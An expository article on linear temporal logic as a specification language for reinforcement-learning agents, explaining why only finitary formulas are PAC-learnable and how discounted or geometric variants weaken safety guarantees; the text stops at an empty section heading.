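# Do learnability limits undermine temporal logic as a way to specify safe objectives?

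## What does it mean to give an agent a goal in temporal logic?

Temporal logic is a branch of formal logic for statements about how things change over time, such as "this will eventually happen" or "this condition will hold until that one does." Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the variety that deals with a single sequence of states. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a language for specifying how computer systems should behave, so that engineers could check a system against a precise statement.

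More recently, researchers have used LTL to state the goals of agents that learn. These agents usually use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, observe what follows, and adjust their behaviour to collect as much as possible of a numerical reward defined by a designer. With LTL, the designer writes a formula instead of a reward, and the agent looks for behaviour that makes the formula true. This is appealing for safety because "never enter this state" takes only two symbols and the state's name. However, a theorem shows that no learner can guarantee near-optimal behaviour from finitely many observations unless a fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. How much this matters for safety depends on exactly how we define a formula, an environment and a guarantee.

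### One task, written twice

*On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) gives the example of a robot on a grid of tiles. The robot starts in the upper left corner. Some tiles are water, and one holds a flag. At each step the robot can stay where it is or try to move to a neighbouring tile, and each attempted move has a 0.1 probability of slipping. The designer wants the robot to reach the flag and never step on water.

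The standard practice is to put a positive reward on the flag and a negative one on each water tile. The designer also picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as a reward now, and the robot maximises the discounted total. Yang computed the chance that a robot trained this way reaches the flag dry, for a range of water penalties. If the penalty is mild, the robot wades through the water because that route is shorter. If it is harsh, the robot stays on its starting tile because that is the surest way to stay dry. The chance of success is close to zero at both ends and peaks for penalties roughly between −0.5 and −4. That range shifts when γ changes from 0.8 to 0.9. It also depends on how the environment behaves, which the designer does not know, since otherwise the robot would have little to learn.

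In LTL the same task is F goal ∧ G ¬water: eventually goal, and always not water. There is no penalty to choose.

### The case against hand-written rewards

Sometimes no penalty works. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent has two routes to a goal. The first passes through a bad state for one step and then always arrives. The second avoids bad states and arrives with probability 1 − p; otherwise, the agent falls into a bad state and stays there forever. If the designer wants to maximise the chance of arriving without ever touching a bad state, the second route is better for any p below 1, because the first always passes through one.

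Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. The first route is worth 0.64 − 0.8r. The second is worth 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr, where 4 is the discounted sum 0.8 + 0.8² + … for an agent stuck in a bad state forever. At p = 0.1, the second route is better once r exceeds 0.16. At p = 0.3, no positive r makes it better, because raising r lowers the second route's value more than the first's. The same is true of the result for any p of 0.2 or more: the first route always wins. The designer cares only whether the agent ever enters a bad state, but the discounted reward adds up all its visits.

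Littman and colleagues note that a reward with a little memory, enough to record whether a bad state has already occurred, can apply the penalty only once and so express the task correctly. The example therefore counts against rewards that depend only on the current state, which are the usual kind.

Hand-written rewards also tend to both specify the task and help the agent learn it. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, separate these jobs into task specification and reward shaping. Designers add shaping rewards because an agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before it earns anything. Mixing the two causes problems, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) documented in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a review of 19 publications on self-driving. In 13 of them, the reward included shaping, such as a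 bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty is usually a reasonable hint, but it also discourages a car from changing lanes to avoid a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

A designer must also choose the reward's weights. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, tuned the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. One group worked without special feedback and adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on the results landed on the pad in only 20% of attempts. A second group also saw a score for how well their weights matched an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The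 groups had five and six people, so the percentages are rough, but the study is hardly evidence that experts know the right weights in advance.

Language models now write many of these rewards, but designing one still means proposing a reward, training an agent on it, looking at the behaviour and revising. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods and found that high scores often came with behaviour nobody intended. Of 67 policies the methods produced for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Another policy, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A temporal logic formula would have prevented this only if somebody had thought to rule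 out excessive force.

### What makes a formula true

The environment is a Markov decision process with a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a starting state, and a function P that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A transition is a move from one state to the next. The learner knows the states and actions but not P.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it maps the whole history so far to a probability for each action, because the right action can depend on the past. For example, if a robot must visit a room and come back, the right action halfway along the corridor depends on whether it has already visited the room. A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over runs, which are infinite sequences of states.

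A labelling function connects runs to formulas by assigning each state the set of basic statements that hold there. The flag tile gets the label "goal", a blue tile gets "water", and an ordinary tile gets no label. Whether a run satisfies a formula depends only on these labels. If the designer forgets to label a puddle, a run in which the robot stands in it can still satisfy G ¬water.

Formulas combine basic statements with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators:

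- X a ("next"): a holds at the next step.
- G a ("always"): a holds now and at every later step.
- F a ("eventually"): a holds now or at some later step.
- a U b ("until"): b holds now or at some later step, and a holds at every step before that.

Two of these are shorthand. F a means the same as "true U a", and G a means the same as ¬F ¬a, since something always holds exactly when its opposite never happens. The operators can also be nested. For a pendulum, F G up is true when the pendulum stays upright from some moment on. Small differences in the formula can matter. Littman and colleagues write their task as ¬bad U goal, which forbids bad states on the way to the goal but permits them afterwards, whereas the robot's formula, F goal ∧ G ¬water, forbids water forever.

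Every run either satisfies a formula or violates it. The satisfaction probability of a policy π for a formula φ, written V(π), is the chance that a run of π in its environment satisfies φ, and V\* is the highest satisfaction probability that policies can achieve. If the robot's policy brings it to the flag and keeps it dry forever with probability 0.93, then V(π) = 0.93. Giving an agent a goal in temporal logic means asking it for a policy whose satisfaction probability is as close as possible to V\*.

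### Which formulas do finitely many steps settle?

Manna and Pnueli's *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* sorts formulas into classes by how their truth depends on finite stretches of a run. Three of these classes matter here.

A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps always determine whether it is true. For example, "a holds for two steps", written a ∧ X a, is finitary with H = 2. A version of the robot's task with a deadline, "reach the flag within 15 steps and stay dry until then", is also finitary, though the formula is very long in plain LTL.

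An "always" property is one for which every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Logicians call this a safety property, a technical term that has little to do with harm. Kupferman (2014) defines these properties using bad prefixes, which are finite beginnings of a run that no continuation can make satisfy the property. For G ¬water, any run that has touched water begins with a bad prefix.

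Conversely, every run that satisfies an "eventually" property does so after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo this. F goal is the standard example. The robot's full task belongs to neither class, as the table shows.

| Formula | Can finitely many steps show it true? | Can finitely many steps show it false? |
|---|---|---|
| a ∧ X a | Yes, by the second step | Yes, by the second step |
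| G ¬water | No, water may still come | Yes, on the first contact with water |
| F goal | Yes, on arrival | No, the robot may still arrive |
| F goal ∧ G ¬water | No, water may still come | Only if the robot touches water |

A formula is finitary exactly when it is both an "always" property and an "eventually" property. It is easy to see that every finitary formula is both. If the first H steps settle the formula, then those steps are enough to prove that a violating run violates it, which makes it an "always" property, and that a satisfying run satisfies it, which makes it an "eventually" property.

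The other direction needs an argument because it requires a single H that works for all runs. Suppose a formula is in both classes. Then every run has a finite beginning that settles whether the formula holds. Suppose also, for contradiction, that no fixed H is enough, so there are unsettled beginnings of every length. Cutting an unsettled beginning short leaves an unsettled beginning, so the unsettled beginnings form a tree in which each one branches into its unsettled one-step extensions. The tree is infinite, and each node has finitely many branches because there are finitely many possible labels. By König's lemma, an infinite tree with finite branching contains an infinite path. That path is a run with no settled beginning, which contradicts the fact that every run has one. So some H works for every run.

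*On Clopen Specifications* obtains the same equivalence from topology, where the two classes correspond to closed and open sets. A formula's class depends on its meaning, so its syntax can mislead. For example, F goal ∨ G ¬goal contains both unbounded operators, but it is true of every run and therefore finitary, with H = 0. Spot, a temporal logic library, can identify a formula's class and has a separate code for formulas in both.

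### What would count as learning a formula?

Since the learner does not know P, it has to estimate what it needs from samples, and samples can be unlucky. The usual standard, "probably approximately correct" or PAC, allows for this in two ways. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, apply it to formulas as follows. Pick an error ε > 0 and a failure chance δ between 0 and 1. The learner draws N transitions and returns a policy π, and it must achieve

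P( V(π) ≥ V\* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability is over the luck of the samples. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, if the best possible policy succeeds with probability 0.9, the learner has to return a policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.85, and it may fail to do so in at most one training run in a hundred.

The number of samples N must also stay within a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. The polynomial may depend on the formula but not on the transition probabilities. This makes the guarantee usable, because a learner that does not know the probabilities can still work out when it has enough samples. A formula is PAC-learnable if one algorithm meets this standard in every environment and under every labelling function. Discounted rewards meet the standard, despite their faults as descriptions of a task.

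What an agent can learn also depends on how it gets its samples. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can try actions only in the state it is currently in, though it can be reset to the starting state. Yang and colleagues give the learner a generative model, a sampler that accepts any state and action and returns a next state drawn with the correct probability, without revealing that probability. With a good simulator, the designer could place the robot beside the water and have it try the same step a thousand times without first walking it there. A learner with a generative model can do anything an ordinary reinforcement learner can, so any task that is impossible to learn with the sampler is also impossible to learn without it.

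### Two readings of the result

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, which excludes G ¬water, F goal and the robot's whole task. On one reading, the infinite horizon causes the problem. Real robots run for a limited time, so a designer can replace "never" with "not within the next H steps" and regain the PAC guarantee. Jothimurugan and colleagues remark that finitary specifications are often sufficient in practice.

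On the other reading, the infinite horizon merely exposes a wider inability to guarantee long-run safety. Any finite set of observations can miss a rare transition, and that transition may be catastrophic. Yang and colleagues point out that for a formula outside the finitary class, no sample size guarantees that the learned policy is near-optimal, and they call this unacceptable in applications that need strong guarantees.

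## What exactly has been proved unlearnable, and why?

Yang and colleagues prove that a formula is learnable if and only if it is finitary. Finitary formulas are learnable because each one translates into a reward that depends on a fixed number of steps, and good algorithms for such rewards already exist. No algorithm can learn any other formula, even with unlimited computing power, because the PAC standard limits only the number of samples.

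If a formula is not finitary, then whatever rule a designer uses to set the number of samples N in advance, there is an environment in which the learner fails with probability greater than δ. The proof shows how to build that environment.

### Two environments that look the same

The formula F h means "eventually reach h". Two example environments each have three states: a start state, h and q. Once the agent enters h or q, it stays there forever. In the start state it can choose between two actions, a1 and a2. Either action moves it on with probability p and otherwise leaves it there. In environment 1, a1 leads to h and a2 leads to q. Environment 2 swaps these destinations and is otherwise identical.

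An agent that knew which environment it was in would repeat the action that leads to h until it got there. Since the run never ends, it would reach h with probability 1 however small p is, so V\* = 1 in both environments.

The proof begins by showing that no policy does well in both. Both actions move the agent on with the same probability, so a policy has no influence on when the agent leaves the start state, only on where it goes. Suppose that at the moment of leaving, the policy picks a1 with probability x. The agent then lands in h with probability x in environment 1 and 1 − x in environment 2. The policy may change x over time, but the two chances add up to 1 at every step, so they also add up to 1 overall:

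V(π) in environment 1 + V(π) in environment 2 = 1.

To be within ε of the best in both environments, a policy would need to succeed with probability at least 1 − ε in each. If ε is below 1/2, the two probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible here. A policy that tosses a coin gets 0.5 in both, and no policy can guarantee more without information about which environment it is in.

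Samples from h and q don't help the learner tell the two environments apart, because those states behave identically in both. A sample from the start state helps only if it shows an exit, meaning a move to h or q. If every sample from the start state leads back to it, the data are equally likely in both environments, so the learner returns each policy with the same probability in both. None of these policies is near-optimal in both environments, so in at least one of them, a learner that has seen no exit returns a near-optimal policy at most half the time.

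It remains to work out how often the learner sees no exit. Each sample from the start state misses with probability 1 − p, so N samples all miss with probability at least (1 − p)^N. Yang and colleagues generously assume that a learner that sees even one exit gets everything right. Even so, in one of the two environments it fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. The PAC standard allows a failure chance of δ, so we need ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which rearranges to

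N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ below 1/2, both logarithms are negative and the ratio is positive.

The same two environments show that G ¬q, "never enter q", is also unlearnable. Every run that leaves the start state ends in h or q, and runs that never leave have probability zero. The probability of avoiding q therefore equals the probability of reaching h, so the same bound applies. If we put the robot example's flag at h and the water at q, then, as Yang notes, the robot cannot be guaranteed to learn F goal, G ¬water or the two combined. The move into q is a catastrophic transition because it violates the specification and cannot be undone. Each environment has a perfectly safe policy, but the learner may return one that is certain to end up in the water.

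### How large N has to be

When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly proportional to 1/p. At δ = 0.1, it is about 1.61/p.

| Exit probability p | Samples needed at δ = 0.1 | At δ = 0.01 | Time for δ = 0.1, at one sample a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 38 | 16 seconds |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 3,911 | 27 minutes |
| One in a million | 1.6 million | 3.9 million | 19 days |
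| One in a billion | 1.6 billion | 3.9 billion | 51 years |

A stricter δ adds little to the number of samples needed, as the table shows. The error ε does not appear in the bound, so a designer who accepts an error of 0.49 needs as many samples as one who insists on 0.01. The bound is exact for this pair of environments, because a learner that samples the start state N times, follows whatever exit it sees, and tosses a coin if it sees none fails with probability ½(1 − p)^N.

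With a fast simulator, even a billion samples may be practical, but the designer has to choose N without knowing p. Suppose the designer's rule gives one million samples for three states and two actions at δ = 0.1. If p is one in ten million, the learner sees no exit about 90% of the time, and in one of the environments it fails at least 45% of the time instead of the permitted 10%. If the rule gives a billion samples, a p a thousand times smaller has the same effect. Since p can be arbitrarily close to zero, the number of samples needed has no upper bound.

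The PAC definition requires N to be polynomial, but Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that the theorem rules out more than efficient learning. The proof works for any function of the number of states, the number of actions, ε and δ, however fast it grows, because the function returns one finite number for any given inputs.

### From one formula to every other

The theorem covers every non-finitary formula, including complicated ones that look nothing like F h. Yang and colleagues prove this by showing that each such formula contains a loop that a run can repeat any number of times and an exit that changes the verdict. They call a sequence of labels with this structure an uncommittable word.

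The definition uses four finite label sequences, A, B, C and D. A run that goes through A and then repeats B forever satisfies the formula, but a run that goes through A, repeats B any finite number of times, goes through C and then repeats D forever violates it. The definition also covers the reverse case, where the first run violates the formula and the second satisfies it. In both cases, no finite number of repetitions of B is enough to determine whether the run satisfies the formula.

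| Formula | Loop | Exit | Verdict if the run stays in the loop | Verdict if it exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬water | Standing on a dry tile | Stepping into water | Satisfied | Violated |
| F goal | Wandering away from the flag | Reaching the flag | Violated | Satisfied |
| F G up | Pendulum upright | Pendulum falls and stays down | Satisfied | Violated |
| G F charger ("visit the charger again and again") | Visiting the charger | Leaving it for good | Satisfied | Violated |

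A finitary formula has no uncommittable word. If the first H steps determine whether the formula holds, a run that exits after more than H rounds has the same first H labels as a run that never exits, so the formula must hold for both or for neither.

Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads a run's labels one at a time. Whether the run satisfies the formula depends on which of the machine's states recur forever. A loop in the machine is accepting if a run that repeats it forever satisfies the formula, and rejecting otherwise.

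If a formula is not an "eventually" property, some reachable accepting loop has a path to a rejecting loop, which provides the pieces A, B, C and D. To see why, suppose there is no such accepting loop. If no accepting loop is reachable at all, the formula is false on every run, which makes it finitary and therefore an "eventually" property. If accepting loops are reachable, a run that has entered one can never get to a rejecting loop. Every run that satisfies the formula then does so for good after finitely many steps, which is the definition of an "eventually" property. Both cases contradict the starting assumption.

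The same argument, with accepting and rejecting swapped, shows that a formula that is not an "always" property has a rejecting loop that can lead to an accepting loop. A formula is finitary exactly when it is both an "always" and an "eventually" property, so every non-finitary formula fails at least one of these conditions and therefore has an uncommittable word.

Both environments are built from the word and begin with a chain of states whose labels spell A and then B. At the end of B, the agent chooses a1 or a2. It then repeats B with probability 1 − p and leaves with probability p. One exit leads to a second copy of B that repeats forever, and the other leads to C and then D. The two environments differ only in which action leads to which exit. If the run that repeats B forever satisfies the formula, then satisfying the formula means reaching the second copy of B, just as it meant reaching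 h before, so the same lower bound holds. If the run through C and D satisfies it instead, the agent has to reach C.

The proof can use any labels because the definition of PAC-learnable covers every labelling function. It also relies on the number of states depending only on the lengths of the four pieces, which the formula determines. Lowering p therefore makes the problem harder without allowing the learner more samples.

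### What fifteen algorithms did

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms depend on p in practice. They combined five published ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with three standard learning methods (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA) to get 15 algorithms. For the first task, F h in the three-state environment, they tried five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 values of N from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they trained the algorithm repeatedly and measured how often its policy came within 0.1 of the best possible satisfaction probability.

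At each value of p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as N grew, but the rise took more samples when p was smaller. The algorithms thus learned an "unlearnable" formula once they had enough data, but their users can't tell whether they have enough in a new environment. The experiment also somewhat favors the algorithms, because Yang and colleagues chose settings, such as the learning rate, under which all 15 converged within 100,000 steps. Nobody could do that for an environment with an unknown p.

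The second task was to reach a goal on a grid where some cells trap the agent forever. Each attempted move failed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, leaving the agent in place. The results were similar, but every move had at least a 0.1 chance of succeeding, so we can learn little from this task about rare transitions.

Yang and colleagues write that the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate "grows exponentially" as p decreases. This seems to conflict with the bound, which grows only as 1/p. If the number of samples were exponential in 1/p, doubling every time 1/p rose by 50, for example, it would double almost 20 times between p = 0.1 and p = 0.001, from at least 16 samples to more than 14 million. But every algorithm converged within 100,000 samples.

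The likely explanation is the spacing of the five values of p in the experiment. Each is about a third of the one before, so a quantity proportional to 1/p roughly triples at each step and grows exponentially in the number of steps. The experiments therefore support the claim that existing algorithms need more samples as p falls, but they do not show that the number needed is much larger than the bound.

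### A parallel result for "always" properties

At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of "always" properties. Their pair of environments is closer to the kind of accident that safety engineers worry about. We can picture each environment as two rooms. The agent starts in room A and can stay there or move to room B, from which it cannot return. The formula requires that no accident ever happens. In the first environment, room A is safe and every step in room B carries a small chance p of an accident. In the second, room A carries that risk and room B is safe.

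Again, no policy is near-optimal in both environments. In the first, a near-optimal policy must stay in room A forever with probability at least 1 − ε. In the second, the same policy stays in room A until the accident, which eventually happens, so the policy fails with probability at least 1 − ε.

Alur and colleagues use a slightly different measure of learning, in which the learner returns a new policy at every step and may return at most N bad ones over an endless run. Again, N cannot depend on the transition probabilities. Suppose N is 1,000 and the learner must stay within this limit with 90% confidence. If at most 1,000 of its first 2,001 policies are bad in the first environment, then at least 1,001 are good there, and these are all bad in the second. So no single sequence of policies stays within the limit in both environments.

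Now let p be one in 20,000. In either environment, the learner then has at least a 90% chance of getting through those 2,001 steps without an accident. Until an accident happens, the data look exactly as they would in a third environment where both rooms are safe. On the same data, the learner would have to keep within each environment's limit at least 80% of the time, which is a contradiction because it can never keep within both limits at once.

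The harmless third environment also shows that letting the learner decide when to stop would not help in the example with the rooms. In the example with h and q, the learner could keep sampling until it saw an exit, which would happen eventually. In the rooms, the accident it is waiting for may be impossible. A learner that always stops eventually must also stop in the harmless environment, usually within some number of steps K. If p is small enough, the two dangerous environments also look harmless for K steps, and in one of them the learner is wrong close to half the time.

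Alur and colleagues show that the class of "always" properties contains at least one formula that no algorithm can learn, which leaves open whether others in the class might be learnable. Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula is unlearnable, so the learnable formulas are exactly the finitary ones. Their theorem also applies to learners that can sample the outcome of any action in any state, while Alur and colleagues consider only learners that act in the environment and reset it.

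Alur and colleagues extend the result from logic to rewards. Suppose a designer gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step up to the first accident and 0 for every step afterwards. The long-run average reward is then 1 for a run without accidents and 0 for any other run, so maximising it is the same as maximising the chance of satisfying the formula. Therefore, no PAC algorithm exists for long-run average rewards either.

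### Why not translate the formula into a reward?

Translating the formula into a discounted reward, which is PAC-learnable, is not a general way around the theorem. For "eventually" and "always" properties, Alur and colleagues prove that no such translation is right for all transition probabilities, whatever the discount factor, even if the reward can depend on the entire history.

Discounted rewards can favor the wrong action, as an example from Jothimurugan and colleagues shows. An agent must eventually reach a goal. Action a1 takes it there at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it stuck elsewhere forever. Action a2 takes it to a waiting state, from which it moves to the goal with probability p at each step. Action a2 is better for "eventually reach the goal" because it succeeds with probability 1. But if the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the goal, with discount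 factor γ, a2 has the higher expected discounted reward only if γ is greater than 1/(1 + p). At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.005, the expected discounted reward is 49.5 for a1 and only about 32.8 for a2, so the agent chooses a1.

A designer who knew p could solve this by choosing a γ closer to 1. Some of the reward constructions that Yang and colleagues tested guarantee that the optimal policy for the reward is also optimal for the formula once a parameter such as γ passes a threshold. However, the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer who doesn't know them can't tell what value to give γ, just as they couldn't tell how many samples to draw.

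### The scope of the theorem

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold across all environments, so one family of difficult environments is enough to make a formula unlearnable. It does not rule out learning in a particular environment. Yang gives the example of cart-pole, a standard benchmark in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced. The formula is G up, which is not finitary, yet many algorithms do very well at it. But no algorithm can have a guarantee that would still hold if, in Yang's example, the cart and pole were on a planet with unknown laws of physics.

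The theorem also assumes that the learner has no prior knowledge of the transition probabilities. If the designer of the two-environment example knew that p was at least 0.001, then 1,609 samples would be enough at δ = 0.1. Yang and colleagues list prior knowledge as one way forward. Another is to accept a best-effort guarantee. They cite an algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger for "eventually" properties, which runs for a set time and returns a policy together with the ε it can guarantee. That ε may be 1, which makes the guarantee empty, but the user can see this from the result.

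The theorem also does not rule out learning in the limit, where a learner's policies approach optimal but the learner never knows how close they are. Alur and colleagues left open whether one algorithm could do this for all of LTL. Yang later proved a related result, that for every infinite-horizon LTL formula there is a sequence of PAC-learnable objectives whose near-optimal policies approach the best possible satisfaction probability. Such results are more useful to someone who can keep learning indefinitely than to someone who has to decide on a given day whether a robot is ready to leave the laboratory.

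Finally, the theorem concerns learning a policy. It does not affect writing a formula or checking a system whose transition probabilities are known. G ¬q has the same precise meaning in both environments because it forbids the same state in each. Alur and colleagues note that when the probabilities are known, there is well-developed theory and software for computing a policy with the highest chance of satisfying an LTL formula, including infinite-horizon formulas. In the two-environment example, a designer who knew the probabilities could see which action leads to h.

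## Is the infinite horizon the real cause?

An infinite horizon does not by itself make an objective unlearnable, even though the theorem separates formulas that a fixed number of steps settles from formulas that need an endless run. Discounted reward is the standard example of a learnable objective that covers an endless run. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the discounted total can reach 100, and everything after step 1,000 adds at most 0.0043. A learner can ignore those steps and still come close to the best policy.

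Long-run average reward is also defined over an infinite run and involves no logic, yet Yang notes that it has no PAC guarantee without extra assumptions about the environment. The average does not depend on any finite number of early steps. For example, an agent that earns 1 at each of its first million steps and 0 afterward has a long-run average of 0. However long a learner watches, later steps can still move the average from one extreme to the other.

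### Continuity

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) turns this difference into a general criterion. It treats an objective as any function that gives each run a number. The objective is continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps have values within ε of each other. Every continuous objective is PAC-learnable.

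| Objective | How far can steps after H move the value? | PAC-learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward, 0 to 1 per step | At most γ^H/(1 − γ) | Yes |
| Finitary formula | Not at all, once H is large enough | Yes |
| Long-run average reward, 0 to 1 per step | From 1 to 0 | No |
| G ¬water | From 1 to 0 | No |

The proof reduces the problem to a finite horizon. If the designer allows an error of ε, the proof picks H so that steps after H can change a run's value by at most ε/3. It then scores each run as if, after its first H steps, the run repeated some fixed state and action forever. This score is within ε/3 of the run's true value and depends only on the first H steps, so it is an ordinary finite-horizon reward that is zero until step H and then equals the score. Since the score can depend on everything that has happened, the learner treats each possible history as a separate state.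 An existing PAC algorithm then finds a policy within ε/3 of the best for the new score. The new score can differ from the true value by ε/3 for this policy and by another ε/3 for the truly best policy, so the total error is at most ε.

This method is very inefficient. With three states and two actions, there are about 60 million possible 10-step histories. The 2023 paper therefore drops the polynomial limit and requires only that the designer can fix some finite number of samples in advance. Discounted rewards have their own, far more efficient algorithms.

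To run the method, a learner also has to find H and calculate the scores. It can do both if the objective is computable, meaning that a program can read the run step by step and print the objective's value to any desired accuracy. The program must print each approximation in finite time, so it can have read only a finite beginning of the run, which is why every computable objective is continuous. To find H, the learner tests the program on all beginnings of length 1, then 2, and so on, until it reaches a length at which the program never tries to read past the end.

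For formulas, the new criterion agrees with the old one. A formula gives each run either 1 or 0, so its dependence on later steps cannot fade gradually. If it is continuous, then for ε = 1/2 there is an H such that runs with the same first H steps have values within 1/2 of each other, and therefore equal. The formula is then finitary, because its value depends only on the first H steps.

Continuity is sufficient for learnability, but Yang and colleagues show it is not necessary. Their counterexample gives the value 0 to a single run, abaabaaab…, in which the stretches of a grow forever, and 1 to all others. This objective is not continuous, but it is learnable. A finite-memory policy in a finite environment has probability zero of producing exactly that run, so a learner can return any such policy and be right. They know of no objective in the literature that resembles this one. The unlearnability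 of average reward and of non-finitary formulas is still established by separate proofs, such as the one with two environments.

### Small changes in probability

Continuity is a property of the objective, defined by comparing runs, and doesn't depend on the environment. Littman and colleagues had earlier described a related problem, that the best policy for a formula can depend strongly on the exact transition probabilities.

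In their example, an agent starts in a good state and has to satisfy the formula G good, "stay in the good state forever". Action a1 keeps it there with probability p1 and action a2 with probability p2. Otherwise the agent leaves permanently. If p1 = 1 and p2 = 0.999999, repeating a1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, while repeating a2 satisfies it with probability 0, because the agent eventually leaves. Exchanging the two numbers changes each by only one in a million, but it turns the best policy into the worst.

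With discounted rewards, by contrast, the best policy in a sufficiently accurate model is nearly optimal in the real environment, a result known as the Simulation Lemma. Littman and colleagues point out that no accuracy short of perfection guarantees this for G good. This matters even without learning, because an engineer who computes the best policy from a model that rounds 0.999999 up to 1 can get a policy that is certain to fail.

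If an objective is continuous, its first H steps nearly determine its value, for some finite H. If each step's probabilities are off by at most η, the probabilities of H-step histories are off by at most about Hη in total, so the value of any policy can change only a little when η is small. Without continuity there is no such H, and a tiny error per step can accumulate indefinitely.

### Formulas that fade

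One way to recover learnability is to keep the syntax of LTL and change its meaning so that late events count less.

Littman and colleagues did this with geometric LTL, in which each operator expires with a fixed probability at every step. If "always" expires with probability 0.001 per step, the agent has to stay in the good state only until then, which takes 1,000 steps on average. In the example above, the safe action still has value 1, but the other action now has value 0.999 instead of 0. A learner with a permitted error of 0.01 may return either action. The formula has become learnable because the difference the learner could not detect now changes the value by less than the permitted error.

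Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that every geometric LTL formula is PAC-learnable. Once all the operators in a formula expire at the same step, the rest of the run no longer matters, and the chance that this has not happened by step H shrinks towards zero as H grows. The proof therefore cuts the run off at a finite step, but that step can be late. If two operators each expire with probability 0.001 per step, they expire together with probability one in a million per step, and it takes about three million steps to bring the chance that they have not done so below 0.05.

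Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a second variant, which Almagor, Boker and Kupferman had proposed for checking systems. It attaches a discount factor λ below 1 to each operator, and a run gets a value between 0 and 1:

- F goal has the value λ^n if the run first reaches the goal at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- G safe has the value 1 − λ^n if the first violation comes at step n, and 1 if there is none.
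- An "and" has the smaller of its two parts' values.

These formulas are PAC-learnable too. The learner only needs to look T = log ε / log λ steps ahead, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. For λ = 0.999 and ε = 0.05, that is about 3,000 steps.

Discounting can drastically change what a formula means. In LTL, G p ∧ F ¬p is a contradiction, since p cannot always hold and also fail at some point. In discounted LTL with λ = 0.999, an agent can get a value of about 0.5 by keeping p true for 693 steps and then breaking it. The robot's task, F goal ∧ G ¬water, also changes meaning. Suppose the robot reaches the flag at step 100, which gives the first part a value of 0.905. If it walks into the water at step 2,000, the second part is worth 0.865, and so is the whole run, because only the smaller value counts. If it waits until step 2,400, the second part is worth more than 0.905,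 so the run is still worth 0.905, the same as if the robot had never entered the water.

Fading formulas also share a fault with discounted rewards. In an example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, the discounted reward wrongly ranks a quick gamble above a slow certainty, and geometric LTL does the same. If "eventually" expires with probability 0.01 per step, the gamble scores 0.495 and the certainty 0.328.

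### What "always safe" costs

If λ is the chance that the geometric operator survives a step, geometric and discounted LTL both give G safe the value 1 − λ^n on a run with a catastrophe at step n. The catastrophe therefore reduces the value of the run by λ^n, which falls as follows when λ = 0.999:

| Step of the catastrophe | Value of the run | Weight of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
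| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.368 |
| 3,000 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 |

At one step per second, step 10,000 comes after 2 hours and 47 minutes. Under the discounted formula, an agent certain to cause a catastrophe at that step scores almost as high as one that never causes any. Now suppose the agent can either accept a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe now and be safe forever afterwards, or take no risk now and face certain catastrophe at step 10,000. The first option lowers its score by 0.0001 and the second by 0.000045, so the best policy chooses certain catastrophe.

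The PAC guarantee does not help because it applies to the discounted value. With ε = 0.05, a learner that meets the guarantee may return a policy that always fails shortly after step 3,000.

A designer can choose a larger λ. With λ = 0.99999, a catastrophe at step 10,000 has a weight of 0.905. But the learner then has to look about 300,000 steps ahead for the same ε, and a catastrophe at step one million has the weight that one at step 10,000 had under the smaller λ. Alur and colleagues describe the best policy for discounted "always" as one that delays the violation as long as possible. That is a sensible aim for a machine that a technician inspects every evening, but it poorly captures the requirement that a violation never happen.

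### Rewards with a parameter to tune

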